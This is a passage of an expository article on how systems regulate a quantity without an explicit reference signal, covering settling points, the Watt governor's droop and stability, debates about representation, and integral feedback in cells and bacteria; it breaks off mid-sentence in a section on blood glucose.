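# Implicit set points and settling points: regulation without a reference signal

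## What does it mean to regulate without a reference signal?

To regulate a quantity is to hold it near a steady value while the conditions around it change. A thermostat regulates the temperature of a room, and a mammal's body regulates its own core temperature. In the standard engineering account, a regulating system contains a reference signal that represents the value to hold, and the system corrects departures from that value. Some systems hold a quantity steady without such a signal. Their target may follow from fixed physical properties, such as the length of a lever, which makes it an *implicit set point*. Or the quantity may come to rest where opposing processes cancel, at a value that physiologists call a *settling point*.

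The Watt governor, the spinning device that kept early steam engines near one speed, had no reference signal. Physiologists have argued since at least the 1970s over whether body weight has a target or only a settling point, and they have a similar argument about body temperature. The same question applies to artificial neural networks, because a network's goal need not be stored as a single number inside it.

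### The parts of a feedback loop

A room thermostat shows how regulation with a reference signal usually works. A sensor measures the *controlled variable*, the quantity that the system keeps steady, which here is the air temperature. The dial supplies the *reference signal*, a separate internal signal that represents the value the controlled variable should have. The *comparator* subtracts the measured value from the reference signal, and the resulting error drives an *effector*, which is any process that changes the controlled variable. In Macmillan's textbook treatment, *Physiological systems are regulated to maintain homeostasis*, the effectors are a furnace and an air conditioner. If the room cools to 18 °C with the dial at 20 °C, the error is 2 degrees, so the furnace burns, the room warms and the error shrinks. Engineers call this negative feedback because the correction opposes the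 deviation that caused it.

Many household thermostats switch the furnace fully on or fully off. Proportional control, in which the effector works harder as the error grows, is mathematically simpler and seems to be closer to how animals work. In *Revisiting concepts of thermal physiology*, Mitchell, Fuller and colleagues report a progressive response of this kind in every temperature-regulating system studied in mammals and birds with a stable body temperature.

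Anyone can read a thermostat's set point from its dial, but an animal's is harder to find. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, held that the reference signals of living things arise inside the organism, out of an experimenter's reach, and that observers know them only indirectly, as states that the organism prefers. At least two other arrangements can also produce a preferred state, so a preferred state is not enough to show that an organism has a reference signal.

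### Three places for a target

When a reference signal carries the target, the target is separate from the mechanism that acts on it. Keijer, Hoevenaars and colleagues (2014), in *Nutrigenomics of Body Weight Regulation*, compare this kind of set point to a car's cruise control, in which the driver picks a speed and the car burns more fuel uphill and brakes downhill to keep it. The driver can reset the speed without changing the rest of the mechanism, and a technician could read the setting off a wire.

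No separate signal represents an implicit set point. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a water tank. One float sits on a lever that opens an outlet valve as the water rises, and a second float opens an inlet valve as the water falls. If someone pours water in steadily, the outlet opens further until it drains as much as arrives, and the level holds at a new, higher mark. When the pouring stops, the level returns to where it began. The way the floats, levers and valves fit together determines that original level, and nothing in the tank represents it. The tank has sensors and effectors and corrects deviations in both directions, so it would be odd to deny that it has a target, but changing the target means altering part of the mechanism, such as the length of a lever.

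A settling point has no dedicated corrector either. Speakman, Levitsky and colleagues (2011) use a lake as their example in *Set points, settling points and some alternative models*. Rain feeds the lake, and water flows out faster when the lake is deeper at its outlet. In a wet period the level rises until outflow matches the larger inflow, and in a dry period it falls until the two match again. Under steady rain the level stays constant, and it returns to that level after a flood, without any valve opening or shutting.

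A body can return to its old weight after a diet without having a set point. Speakman and colleagues imagine a 70 kg man who eats and burns 12 megajoules a day, then cuts his intake to 9. He loses weight, and because a smaller body burns less, the loss stops once he burns 9 megajoules too. When he goes back to eating 12, he gains weight until he burns 12 again, by which point his body has its original composition. This happens without any signal from the fat, because he eats a fixed amount and burns more energy the larger he is. An observer might well conclude, wrongly, that his body had defended its old fat stores.

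### Why the equations look the same

Some arithmetic shows how deep the difficulty goes. Take a tank that receives 10 litres of water a minute and loses 0.5 litres a minute for every litre it holds. If *x* is the number of litres in the tank, the contents change at a rate of

10 − 0.5*x* litres a minute,

which is zero at *x* = 20. The tank therefore settles at 20 litres. But

10 − 0.5*x* = 0.5(20 − *x*),

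and the right-hand side reads like a controller at work: take a reference of 20, subtract the measured level, and correct at half the error per minute. The left-hand side describes a tap and a hole. Since the two expressions are identical, a tank with a tap and a hole and a tank with a comparator set to 20 follow the same curve from any starting level. They also react alike to interference. An extra hose that adds 5 litres a minute brings either of them to 30.

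So you can't tell from a record of the water level, however long, which tank produced it. The difference is in the machinery. No part of the plain tank is set to 20 litres. That level is the inflow of 10 litres a minute divided by 0.5, the fraction of the water that drains each minute, and the only way to change it is to change the tap or the hole. At 20 litres, the plain tank still has 10 litres a minute running through it, while the controlled tank's pump is idle.

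The same step works for any corrector whose output falls in a straight line as the controlled variable rises. Let the output be *c* − *kx*, where *c* is a constant push and *k* says how steeply the push weakens. Then

*c* − *kx* = *k*(*c*/*k* − *x*).

The output is zero at *x* = *c*/*k*, so the corrector behaves as if it compared *x* with *c*/*k*. One part of the mechanism fixes *c* and another fixes *k*, but no signal carries their ratio, which shows up only in the system's behavior. Changing *c* moves the target without changing the strength of correction, so *c* can be used to adjust the target even though its value is not the target value. Changing *k* alters both the target and the strength of correction.

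The body-weight debate centres on a ratio of this sort. Geary (2018), in *Jack Davis and David Wirtshafter on Settling Points and Parsimony*, sets out the mathematics behind a 1977 paper in which Wirtshafter and Davis explained stable weight by negative feedback without a set point. In their model, feedback proportional to body weight, with strength *h*, opposes a constant sensory drive to eat, of strength *s*, and weight settles at *s*/*h*. Tastier food raises *s* and therefore the settling weight. Geary distinguishes a set point, which is an input to the system, from a settling point, which is an output.

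The distinction between regulating with and without a reference signal is less sharp than it seems, because a parameter helps to set the target even when there is a signal. Verveen's *Left- and Right-Regulating Systems* (1979) showed that the target in such a system is the reference signal divided by the sensor's gain, which is the change in the sensor's output per unit change in the controlled variable. Suppose a thermostat has a reference of 2 volts and a sensor that gives 0.1 volts per degree. Its target is 20 °C. If the sensor drifts to 0.125 volts per degree, the target falls to 16 °C, though the reference is still 2 volts. Verveen also allowed that a reference signal may be inside a component that both senses and compares. Failing to find the signal in an animal's brain is therefore only modest evidence that there is none.

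### One scale from settling point to set point

What an observer can measure is how firmly a system holds its value. Suppose that without any correction the controlled variable drifts towards a value *x*_open, at the rate *a*(*x*_open − *x*). Now add a proportional corrector that contributes *b*(*r* − *x*), where *r* is the value at which the corrector does nothing. The system rests at the value *x*\* where the two contributions cancel:

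*a*(*x*_open − *x*\*) + *b*(*r* − *x*\*) = 0.

Dividing by *a*, and writing *G* for *b*/*a*, gives

*x*\* = (*x*_open + *G r*)/(1 + *G*).

*G* is the *loop gain*, the strength of the corrective action relative to the system's passive tendency. The resting value is a weighted average of where the surroundings would take the variable and where the corrector would take it. Verveen reached the same formula without using rates, by defining gain as the correction achieved divided by the error that remains. Engineers have a more direct procedure, described in MIT OpenCourseWare's material on feedback systems. They break the loop at some point, feed in a test signal, and compare what comes back with what went in.

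According to the formula, a lasting change in the surroundings shifts the resting value by the size of that change divided by 1 + *G*. For example, if a room would sit at the outdoor temperature without heating and has a proportional heater whose *r* is 20 °C, a drop in the outdoor temperature from 5 °C to −5 °C lowers the room's resting temperature by 10/(1 + *G*) °C.

| Loop gain *G* | Room when it is 5 °C outside | Room when it is −5 °C outside | Fall in room temperature |
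| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.0 °C | −5.0 °C | 10.0 degrees |
| 1 | 12.5 °C | 7.5 °C | 5.0 degrees |
| 4 | 17.0 °C | 15.0 °C | 2.0 degrees |
| 9 | 18.5 °C | 17.5 °C | 1.0 degree |
| 30 | 19.5 °C | 19.2 °C | 0.3 degrees |

At the top of the table the room simply follows the weather, as a lake follows the rain. At the bottom it looks like a tightly held set point. Nowhere in between does one kind of system turn into the other. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Powers' Definition of Control* makes the general point that a quantitative scheme has no sharp boundaries between cases of control, only larger and smaller values. For a sense of scale, Powers estimated a typical minimum gain of about 30 for people who used a stick to hold a bar of light in place on a screen, so that only about 3% of a disturbance got past them. (Powers writes the gain of a negative-feedback loop as a negative number;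 *G* here is its size.)

Even at a gain of 30 the room stops short of 20 °C, because a proportional corrector needs some remaining error to keep working. Only a different scheme, such as integral control, which accumulates past error, can remove that error. Mitchell and colleagues call *r* the set-point, *x*\* the operating point and the gap between them the load error. They add that warm-blooded animals always produce heat and always have to shed it, so at least one of their effectors is always running and they never rest at a set-point. An idle effector is therefore a poor thing to look for in a living animal.

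The scale ranks systems by how firmly they regulate but doesn't show where the target is. A dial wired to a weak heater leaves the room close to the outdoor temperature, while a float valve with enough leverage can hold a water level steady even though no signal specifies that level. *G* also depends on which process counts as the correction. For the plain tank, if both flows are treated as passive, *x*_open = 20 and *G* = 0. If the same expression is read as 0.5(20 − *x*), all of it is correction towards 20. For an organism, Powers avoided this problem by splitting the loop at the boundary between the organism and its environment. The gain is then the product of two slopes, output per unit of input and input per unit of output, and calculating it requires no assumptions about what is inside the organism.

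Verveen pointed out that a single real corrector pushes in only one direction and has a maximum strength. A stove does nothing when the room is above *r*. Once it burns at full power, each further degree of cooling outdoors cools the room by a degree, however high the gain was before. A firmly regulated quantity can therefore look like a settling point when conditions overwhelm its effectors.

Researchers also disagree about vocabulary. Mitchell and colleagues collected more than two dozen published definitions of "set-point" for body temperature and judged most of them faulty, including those that confuse *r* with *x*\*. *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans* (Müller, Geisler and colleagues, 2018) describes a settling point as involving no feedback control. Geary treats it as a form of negative feedback and lists Speakman and colleagues among those who have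 misunderstood it. A later review by Speakman and Hall, *Models of body weight and fatness regulation*, distinguishes a "dynamic equilibrium" model from a "control theory-settling point" model. Geary has the better case algebraically, because an outflow that rises with the level opposes a rise in the level, whether or not an organ controls it.

### Weights, activations and training

An artificial neural network turns numbers into other numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by *weights*, adds the products and a constant of its own (usually counted among the weights), and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is an *activation*, a number that the network computes while it processes one input. To set the weights, a training program runs the network on examples, scores the output with a formula called the loss, uses calculus to find the small change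 in each weight that would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the cycle many times. *Fine-tuning* continues this process on an already trained network, with new data or a new reward. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed and the loss plays no part. An activation is therefore the closest thing in a network to a signal, while a weight is more like the length of a lever. Before applying its final function, a unit with constant *c* and weight −*k* on an input *x* computes *c* − *kx*, which changes sign at *x* = *c*/*k*, even though no weight stores that ratio and no activation has to equal it. A network could hold a target as an activation, which a researcher might read while the network runs, or only in relations among its weights.

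## Where is the Watt governor's target speed?

A steam engine that drives a mill has to keep a nearly constant speed while its load varies. In the 1780s James Watt solved this problem with a mechanism already used in windmills. It had two metal balls on a turning spindle, which Watt connected to the engine's steam valve.

The engine turns a heavy flywheel, and gears from the flywheel's shaft turn the upright spindle. Two arms hang from the top of the spindle, each with a ball at its end. As the spindle speeds up, the balls swing outwards and rise. Rods connect the arms to a sleeve, which slides up the spindle as the balls rise. A lever connects the sleeve to the throttle, the valve that lets steam into the engine, and closes it as the sleeve rises. The engine then gets less steam, so its torque (turning force) falls, and the load, which is the resistance of the machinery it drives, slows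 it down. If it slows too far, the balls drop and the throttle opens again.

Some engines hardly need a governor. *Governors and the Governing of Prime Movers* (Trinks, 1919), an engineering textbook, gives the example of a ship. The water's resistance to the propeller grows roughly as the square of the speed, so each supply of steam has only one matching speed, which is a settling point. But the load on an engine that drives a generator depends mainly on how many lamps and motors are switched on. If people switch some off, the engine has excess torque and keeps accelerating unless something cuts the steam.

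### What the balls measure

Each ball is a conical pendulum, a weight that circles on a slanting arm. Let *r* be its distance from the spindle, *h* its depth below the point where the arm meets the spindle, *m* its mass, *ω* the spindle's speed in radians per second and *g* the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s². Gravity swings the ball inwards with a turning effect of *mgr* about the top of the arm, and the rotation swings it outwards with a turning effect of *mω*²*rh*. The ball keeps its height when the two are equal, which gives

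*h* = *g*/*ω*².

At 60 revolutions a minute, *ω* is 6.28 radians per second, so the balls circle 0.248 m below the top. At 61 revolutions a minute, they circle 0.240 m below it. This rise of about 8 mm works the throttle. The formula doesn't include mass, so doubling the weight of both balls wouldn't change their height, at least in this ideal version with a weightless sleeve and no friction.

So far, the balls only indicate speed, as a speedometer does. If the arms are 0.30 m long, the balls hang straight down until the spindle reaches about 55 revolutions a minute. Above that, each speed gives the balls a different height, but no speed is special until the throttle and the load are taken into account.

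### Where the steam meets the load

The linkage sets a throttle opening for each height of the balls. Suppose it shuts the throttle when *h* is 0.233 m and opens it just far enough for the full load when *h* is 0.266 m. According to the formula, the balls reach the first height at 62 revolutions a minute and the second at 58. The engine therefore runs at 62 with no load, ignoring its own friction, and at 58 with full load. If the torque changes evenly in between, the engine runs at 60 with half load.

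Engineers call this fall in speed *droop*. Trinks measures it as the difference between the highest and lowest steady speeds divided by their average, which here is 4/60, or 6.7%. The speed falls because a full load needs an open throttle, the throttle is open only when the balls are low, and the balls are low only when the spindle turns more slowly. Siemens (1866) explains in *On Uniform Rotation* that a conical pendulum turns at a uniform speed only if its angle stays constant, and in Watt's governor the angle has to change whenever conditions change.

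The running speed is thus the speed at which the steam that the arms let in just matches the load. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, use a standard simplified model that shows how many parts of the machine contribute. In the model the engine's torque is *T*max cos *ψ*, where *ψ* is the angle between the arms and the spindle and *T*max is the torque with the arms straight down and the throttle fully open. The engine holds a steady speed when its torque equals the load torque *T*, so

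cos *ψ* = *T*/*T*max.

Now *h* is *l* cos *ψ*, where *l* is the length of the arms. If the spindle turns *n* times for each turn of the engine, the engine's steady speed Ω follows from the pendulum formula:

Ω = (1/*n*) √(*g T*max / (*l T*)).

The model is crude, because doubling the load would cut the speed by 29%, whereas a practical linkage works the throttle over a much narrower range of speeds. But it correctly makes the speed depend on gearing, arm length, gravity, valve, load and steam pressure, which raises *T*max as it increases. If the boiler pressure rises while the load stays the same, the old throttle opening supplies too much torque, and the engine settles at a slightly higher speed although nobody has adjusted the governor.

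Faults elsewhere in the engine can also change its speed. Trinks lists tar in the regulating valves of gas engines and overtightened seals around valve spindles among the causes of trouble, because they add forces at the governor's sleeve. If such a force is constant throughout the sleeve's travel, it may only change the speed at which the engine settles. If it varies, it can upset the regulation altogether. He complains of "triangular litigation" among the governor's builder, the engine's builder and the user. Such disputes are unsurprising when no single part contains the target speed.

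### How an operator changes the speed

To change the speed, an operator has to alter the machine. According to Trinks, operators usually do this by adding or removing a constant force at the sleeve, for instance by sliding a weight along a lever or tightening a spring. Extra force holds the balls down, so the spindle must turn faster to lift them to any given height. If the lower rods are as long as the arms, a sleeve that weighs 10% as much as one ball raises *ω*² by 10% at every height, which raises the speed by about 5%.

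| Load | Depth of balls *h* | Speed, weightless sleeve | Speed, weighted sleeve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.233 m | 62.0 rev/min | 65.0 rev/min |
| Half | 0.248 m | 60.0 rev/min | 62.9 rev/min |
| Full | 0.266 m | 58.0 rev/min | 60.8 rev/min |

Changing the gears would also work, as would changing the length of a rod in the linkage so that the throttle shuts at a different height.

The weight or spring is the governor's best candidate for a reference signal. Trinks describes nearly all governors of his day as force balances, in which the measured quantity produces one force and a weight or spring opposes it with a known force. One could call the known force a reference and the sleeve a comparator, and those names fit fairly well if the spring has an adjusting screw. But the known force has no fixed relation to a running speed. It determines which speed corresponds to each height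 of the balls, while the linkage, the steam pressure and the load determine the height. It is an adjustable parameter, like the *c* in the ratio *c*/*k*. The plain Watt governor doesn't even have a separate known force, because the weight of the balls themselves opposes their outward swing.

### Maxwell's moderators

In *On Governors*, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell (1868) classed Watt's device as a *moderator* rather than a governor in the strict sense. Following Siemens, he used the term for devices in which extra driving power still produces extra speed, though much less than it would without the device. He grouped Watt's device with a clockwork regulator, whose circling ball rubs against a case when it turns too fast, and with a brake that pumps water. He kept the word *governor* for machines in which excess speed sets a further part moving, and that part keeps increasing the resistance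 for as long as the excess lasts. These machines return to the same speed after any lasting change of load within their working limits, an early case of integral control.

Maxwell's equation for a moderator gives the final speed as

*V* + (*P* − *R*)/*F*,

where *P* is the driving power, *R* the resistance, *F* the strength of the correction for each unit of speed, and *V* what he called the normal velocity. *V* looks like a target speed, but for the engine in the example it is largely a matter of bookkeeping. Measure torque as a fraction of full load. The torque falls from 1 to 0 as the speed rises from 58 to 62, so *F* is ¼ per revolution a minute. With *V* = 60 and *P* = ½, the full-load speed is 60 + (½ − 1)/¼ = 58. With *V* = 62 and *P* = 0, it is 62 − 1/¼, which is 58 again. The two versions agree at every other load as well, and so does a third with *V* = 58 and *P* = 1. An engineer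 may pick whichever is convenient, since no measurement on the engine could favour one of them.

### Why a stronger governor can make things worse

Making the throttle move further for each change of speed reduces droop. In the example, a linkage that took the throttle from open to shut between 59.5 and 60.5 revolutions a minute would cut the droop to a quarter. Leine (2004), in *The Watt Governor*, identifies the gain with the geometry of the linkage between arms and throttle, and notes that too much gain makes the engine oscillate instead of settling.

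Delay can make the engine's speed oscillate. The flywheel changes speed slowly, and the balls have momentum. When an engine that was running too fast has slowed to the right speed, the balls are still too high and the throttle is still too far shut, so the engine keeps slowing. The balls then fall too far and the engine speeds up too much. Friction takes energy out of each swing, but a stronger linkage puts more in. Maxwell described a governor with adjustable strength that the engineer Fleeming Jenkin built. As the adjustment increased, the regulation grew quicker until the governor broke into a "dancing motion" and the main shaft jerked along with it.

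Maxwell turned this into algebra by writing a small disturbance as a sum of simple motions, each of which grows or shrinks with time, with or without oscillation. The machine is stable only if all of them shrink. Applying his test to the linear equations in Baltieri and colleagues gives a compact condition for the Watt governor:

(*bI*/*m*) × *s* > 1.

Here *b* is the friction on the arms, *I* the flywheel's moment of inertia (its resistance to changes of speed), *m* the mass of a ball, and *s* the droop, the speed lost per unit of added load torque. More friction, a heavier flywheel and a larger droop all make the condition easier to meet. With no droop, it fails whatever the other values are.

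Trinks recounts that from about 1850, inventors introduced governors whose balls could rest at any height at one speed and at no other. On a test stand, this removed the droop. When connected to engines, these governors "hunted", and kept swinging between too fast and too slow until operators added oil-filled dampers, often hiding stabilizing springs inside them. Trinks also criticizes a 1905 textbook by Routh for teaching that governors oscillate because they act too quickly. He replies that progress had come mostly from making them act more quickly. His point is compatible with Maxwell's, because a large correction does harm when it arrives late, so a governor that acts sooner can safely make a larger one.

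### Does the arm angle represent the speed?

Tim van Gelder brought the governor into the philosophy of mind in 1995, proposing it as a model of how thinking might work without computation. He contrasted it with an imaginary computational governor that measures the flywheel's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If the two differ, the computational governor measures the steam pressure, calculates the change in pressure needed, calculates the valve adjustment, makes it and starts again. Watt's governor does the same job without these steps. Van Gelder concluded that it also has no representations, which he defined as states that stand in for something else and so let a system behave appropriately towards that thing.

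Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, disagreed. He pointed out that the flywheel's speed cannot move a valve directly, and that Watt added the spindle and arms to turn the speed into a form that could. On his account, a representation involves what is represented (here, the flywheel's speed), a state that stands for it (the arm angle), and a user that acts on that state (the valve).

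Van Gelder gave four arguments that the angle of the governor's arms does not represent the engine's speed. The first was that engineers explain the governor without mentioning representations. Bechtel replied that the word doesn't matter, because the usual explanation, including van Gelder's, describes how speed affects the arms and how the arms affect the valve. The second was that a correlation between angle and speed would not make one a representation of the other. Bechtel agreed, which is why his account also requires that something use the representation. The third was that angle and speed are not even correlated, because the arms lag behind the speed except when the engine runs steadily. Bechtel answered that a lag only makes the angle somewhat inaccurate, and that anything that can represent can also misrepresent. The fourth, which van Gelder considered the deepest, was that speed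 and angle continuously determine each other, a relation too intricate for the idea of one thing standing in for another. Bechtel saw no conflict, because a state can stand in for a speed and also help to change it.

Bechtel has the stronger argument here, as a breakdown shows. Suppose rust locks the arms at the angle for 58 revolutions a minute and the load then disappears. The throttle stays open and the engine races. The natural diagnosis is that the arms have stopped tracking the speed, which makes sense only if tracking the speed was their function. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) attributes much of the remaining discomfort to the way the governor's parts act on one another by force, which doesn't look like passing information. Isaac thinks the debate relies too heavily on intuitions about such a simple device, and suggests analog computers as a better comparison, in particular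 the MONIAC, which computes with flowing water.

Still, Bechtel's argument concerns the actual speed. Whether any part of the machine represents the desired speed is a separate question, and nothing in his three-part scheme does. Van Gelder's imaginary governor needs the desired speed for its second step, and Watt's governor has no such step. So van Gelder was probably wrong about the arm angle, but his comparison shows a real difference between the two machines.

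### A prediction in the machine or in the observer

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, seems to offer a way to restore the target. It treats an organism as if it predicted its own sensations and acted to make them match the predictions. The predictions come from a *generative model*, a set of assumptions about how hidden causes produce those sensations. Baltieri and colleagues built such a model for the Watt governor to test how widely this description can be applied.

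In their version the governor senses the arm angle *ψ* and predicts an angle *ψ*₀. They assume that the sensing is noisy and that the hidden state behind it drifts towards *ψ*₀. They then make the drift very fast, so that the prediction is always *ψ*₀, and choose the remaining constants to suit the engine. Reducing the prediction error yields the rule that the engine's speed changes at the rate

−(*T*max sin *ψ*₀/*I*) (*ψ* − *ψ*₀).

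Ordinary mechanics gives this same equation for small disturbances. The equation can describe an agent correcting the gap between what it senses and what it expects, or a flywheel slowing down because it is getting too little steam. The first section's tank with a tap and a hole also allowed these two kinds of reading.

Baltieri and colleagues conclude that the model belongs to the observer. The noise terms and the very fast drift are the scientist's assumptions, and searching for them inside the machine would be a category mistake. They add that one could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment. The predicted angle, *ψ*₀, would also be an odd place for a desired speed, because in their equations it depends on the load, through cos *ψ*₀ = *T*/*T*max. The supposed expectation therefore shifts whenever somebody connects another machine to the engine.

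*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) also distinguishes having a model from being one. An outside observer can count the governor as a model of its surroundings because its shape suits the engine it controls, but the governor contains no model that it could use. The commentary proposes that scientists may say a system has a model if assuming so leads to new, testable predictions. The active-inference description of the governor doesn't meet this standard, because it was built to reproduce equations that engineers already had.

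A toy that Leine built for his students shows what a stored target looks like. It has spinning LEGO arms, a sensor that measures how high they have risen, and a small computer in place of the throttle. The program subtracts the sensor reading from 15, multiplies the result by 4, and sets the motor's power to the answer, limited to the range from 0 to 7. The target is the number 15, which anyone can find in the program and change without touching the arms. However, it is an arm position rather than a speed, and the arms may settle short of it, as with any proportional corrector.

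## Can a target stored only in rates and parameters be held exactly?

The LEGO governor can miss its stored target, so a reference signal doesn't guarantee exact regulation. Exactness depends on how the system uses its error.

### Correcting by accumulated error

The proportional heater in the first section always left the room short of 20 °C. An *integral* controller instead changes its output at a rate proportional to the error. If *u* is the heater's output and *K* a constant, then

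d*u*/d*t* = *K*(20 − *x*).

The output *u* rises while the room is below 20 °C, falls while it is above, and stops changing only at exactly 20 °C, where it need not be zero. When it is 5 °C outside, *u* settles at the level that holds the room 15 degrees above the outdoor temperature, and when it is −5 °C, at the level that holds it 25 degrees above. The weather therefore changes the heater's output but not the resting temperature. The name "integral control" comes from calculus, where a running total, here of past errors, is called an integral.

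This holds only if the room's temperature settles. *Antithetic Integral Feedback ensures robust perfect adaptation in noisy biomolecular networks* (Briat, Gupta and Khammash, 2014) gives the example of a system that moves away from equilibrium when left alone. Integral correction alone can't stabilize it, but adding strong enough proportional correction can. The disturbance also has to be constant. If the outdoor temperature kept falling by a degree an hour, the heater's output would always lag behind and the room would stay slightly too cold.

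The number 20 in the equation looks like a reference signal, but the controller can do without one. Take a store *z* that fills at a constant rate *c* and empties at a rate *kx*:

d*z*/d*t* = *c* − *kx*.

In the first section, *c* − *kx* was the corrective push itself, but here it is the rate at which the push changes. The store, *z*, therefore stops changing only when *x* = *c*/*k*. If *z* drives whatever raises *x*, and the system settles, *x* rests exactly at *c*/*k*, although no signal carries that ratio.

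Such a store is harder to build out of molecules. The more molecules of a kind a cell has, the faster it usually loses them, so the store leaks. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations* describes a common solution, in which an enzyme working at full capacity breaks down a fixed number of molecules a minute, however many there are.

### Two molecules that destroy each other

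Briat and colleagues proposed a different solution, *antithetic integral feedback*. To regulate the number *x* of some protein in a cell, they add two kinds of controller molecule. The cell makes *Z*₁ at a constant rate *μ* and *Z*₂ at a rate *θx*, which rises with the amount of protein. When a *Z*₁ meets a *Z*₂, they destroy each other. Any *Z*₁ left over promotes production of the protein. If *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the amounts and *η* is how readily the two react, then

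d*z*₁/d*t* = *μ* − *ηz*₁*z*₂

d*z*₂/d*t* = *θx* − *ηz*₁*z*₂.

Each encounter removes one molecule of each kind, so the last terms are identical. Subtracting one equation from the other removes them:

d(*z*₁ − *z*₂)/d*t* = *μ* − *θx*.

The store is the difference between the two amounts, and it stops changing only when *x* = *μ*/*θ*, however the rest of the cell affects the protein.

In one of their simulations *μ* is 3 and *θ* is 1, so the target is 3 protein molecules. *Z*₁ drives production of messenger RNA, the copy of a gene from which the cell makes protein. Partway through, each messenger begins to yield protein twice as fast. The average amounts at rest follow from the reaction rates:

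| Average number of molecules | Before the change | After the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protein | 3 | 3 |
| Messenger RNA | 1 | 0.5 |
| *Z*₁ | 3 | 1.5 |

Briat and colleagues also simulated a cell whose protein directly slows its own production, and the protein did not return to its old level. In a simple version without noise, where the messenger's production rate is 18/(3 + *x*), the protein starts at 3 and settles at about 4.7 after the same change. Without feedback, it would reach 6.

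The controller holds *μ*/*θ* exactly only as an average, across many cells or over a long time in one cell. Chemical reactions in a cell happen at random moments, so the number of proteins in any one cell keeps fluctuating. This randomness can help, because strong correction can make the protein level oscillate forever in the equations without noise, while the average still settles in the noisy version of the same gene circuit. *Z*₁ can only add protein, so the controller can't bring the level down if the cell already makes too much on its own.

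Briat and colleagues call the production of *Z*₁ the "reference" reaction and the mutual destruction the "comparison" reaction. The names are reasonable, but the target is still a ratio of two rates. It isn't stored in the amount of *Z*₁, which halved in the example while the target stayed at 3. Raising *θ* to 2 would lower the target to 1.5 with *μ* unchanged, just as a drifting sensor lowers a thermostat's target. Whether *μ* counts as a signal depends on the cell. It is a fixed parameter if a gene runs at a constant rate, but it works much like a signal if a chemical from outside sets that rate.

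### A test in living cells

Aoki, Lillacci and colleagues (2019), in *A universal biomolecular integral feedback controller for robust perfect adaptation*, built the circuit in the bacterium *E. coli*. They used two proteins from another bacterium, SigW as *Z*₁ and RsiW as *Z*₂. SigW switches on the genes for the protein AraC and a green fluorescent protein, whose glow the researchers measured. AraC switches on the gene for RsiW, which binds SigW and disables it. The researchers could move the target by adding two chemicals to the culture, which adjusted the production of SigW and RsiW separately.

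The researchers disturbed the circuit by making the cells produce an enzyme that destroys AraC and the fluorescent protein. In cells with the whole circuit, the steady glow hardly changed under several combinations of the two chemicals. In cells without the gene for RsiW, and so without feedback, it fell by more than 40% in most conditions. The researchers then replaced the fluorescent protein with an enzyme that the bacteria needed for growth, and cooled the cultures from 37 °C to 30 °C. At the one setting they tested, bacteria with feedback kept their growth rate, while those without it grew much more slowly.

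Real cells break two assumptions of the theory. Genes have a maximum rate of production, so correction can run out. Growing cells also dilute their contents, so the store leaks. To see what a leak does, suppose that *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ in the earlier example also disappear at a rate of 0.1 per molecule. Then

d(*z*₁ − *z*₂)/d*t* = 3 − *x* − 0.1(*z*₁ − *z*₂),

and, without noise, the protein rests at about 2.73 before the change and 2.86 after it. This is far better than doubling, but the resting level once again depends on the load. A leaky integrator behaves like a strong proportional corrector.

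Aoki and colleagues chose SigW and RsiW partly because they are stable, and put two copies of the controlled genes in the circuit to reduce saturation. They still saw full compensation for the destructive enzyme only over about a threefold range of output. Outside that range errors appeared, but they were always smaller than in cells without feedback. The glow also tended to vary more from cell to cell with feedback. The same team proved that in noisy cells, any controller that achieves this kind of exactness for an unknown network must contain the antithetic arrangement, although other designs also work when there is no noise.

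### How bacteria return to their usual tumbling rate

*E. coli* swims in straight runs separated by tumbles, each of which turns it in a random new direction. Receptors on its surface detect attractive chemicals and control how often it tumbles. If the concentration of an attractant suddenly rises everywhere, the receptors become less active and the bacterium tumbles less. After some minutes it tumbles at its old rate again, although the attractant is still there. Biologists call this *adaptation*, and it lets the bacterium detect the next change.

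Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, explained how the return can be so precise. An enzyme called CheR attaches small chemical tags (methyl groups) to the receptors, which makes them more active. Another enzyme, CheB, removes the tags. In the simplest form of the model, CheR works at full capacity and CheB acts only on active receptors. If *A* is the activity of the receptors, *V*R and *V*B are the enzymes' maximum rates and *K* describes how readily CheB binds, the number of tags changes at the rate

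*V*R − *V*B *A*/(*K* + *A*).

This is zero only when

*A* = *K V*R/(*V*B − *V*R).

With *V*R = 1, *V*B = 3 and *K* = 10, the activity always returns to 5, because the concentration of attractant doesn't appear in the formula. A lasting rise in attractant changes how many tags the receptors carry at rest, and the tags offset its effect. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) showed in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* that this model already contains integral control, with no reference signal added, and argued that any robust version of perfect adaptation needs it in some form.

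Earlier models achieved adaptation by giving every rate just the right value. Barkai and Leibler randomly raised or lowered all the rates and enzyme amounts in a fuller model by a factor of two, and more than 80% of the altered models still adapted to within about 15%. The resting activity was much more sensitive to parameter changes. In the simple formula, raising *V*R from 1 to 1.2 moves it from 5 to about 6.7. This matches an older observation that genetically identical bacteria tumble at quite different rates, though each returns to its own rate. Barkai and Leibler suggested that chance differences in the amount of CheR were a cause, since a cell has few copies of it.

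A moving bacterium may also spend much of its time away from the baseline. As Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014) point out in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, a return to the baseline is guaranteed only when the input stays constant, and a swimming cell keeps changing its own input. While the cell swims towards food, this keeps its tumbling suppressed, which helps it continue in that direction.

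### Blood glucose and the number of beta cells

Insulin lowers blood glucose, and beta cells in the pancreas release more of it when glucose rises. This loop works within minutes to hours. On its own it behaves like a proportional corrector, so glucose should settle at a higher level if the body becomes less sensitive to insulin, as often happens with obesity. But fasting glucose in healthy people stays within about 10% of 5 millimoles per litre across an almost tenfold range of insulin sensitivity.

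Karin, Swisa and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamical compensation in physiological circuits*, explain this with a slower loop, which they took from an earlier model by Topp and colleagues. Glucose affects how fast beta cells multiply and how fast they die. If *β* is the working mass of beta cells and *g* the glucose level,

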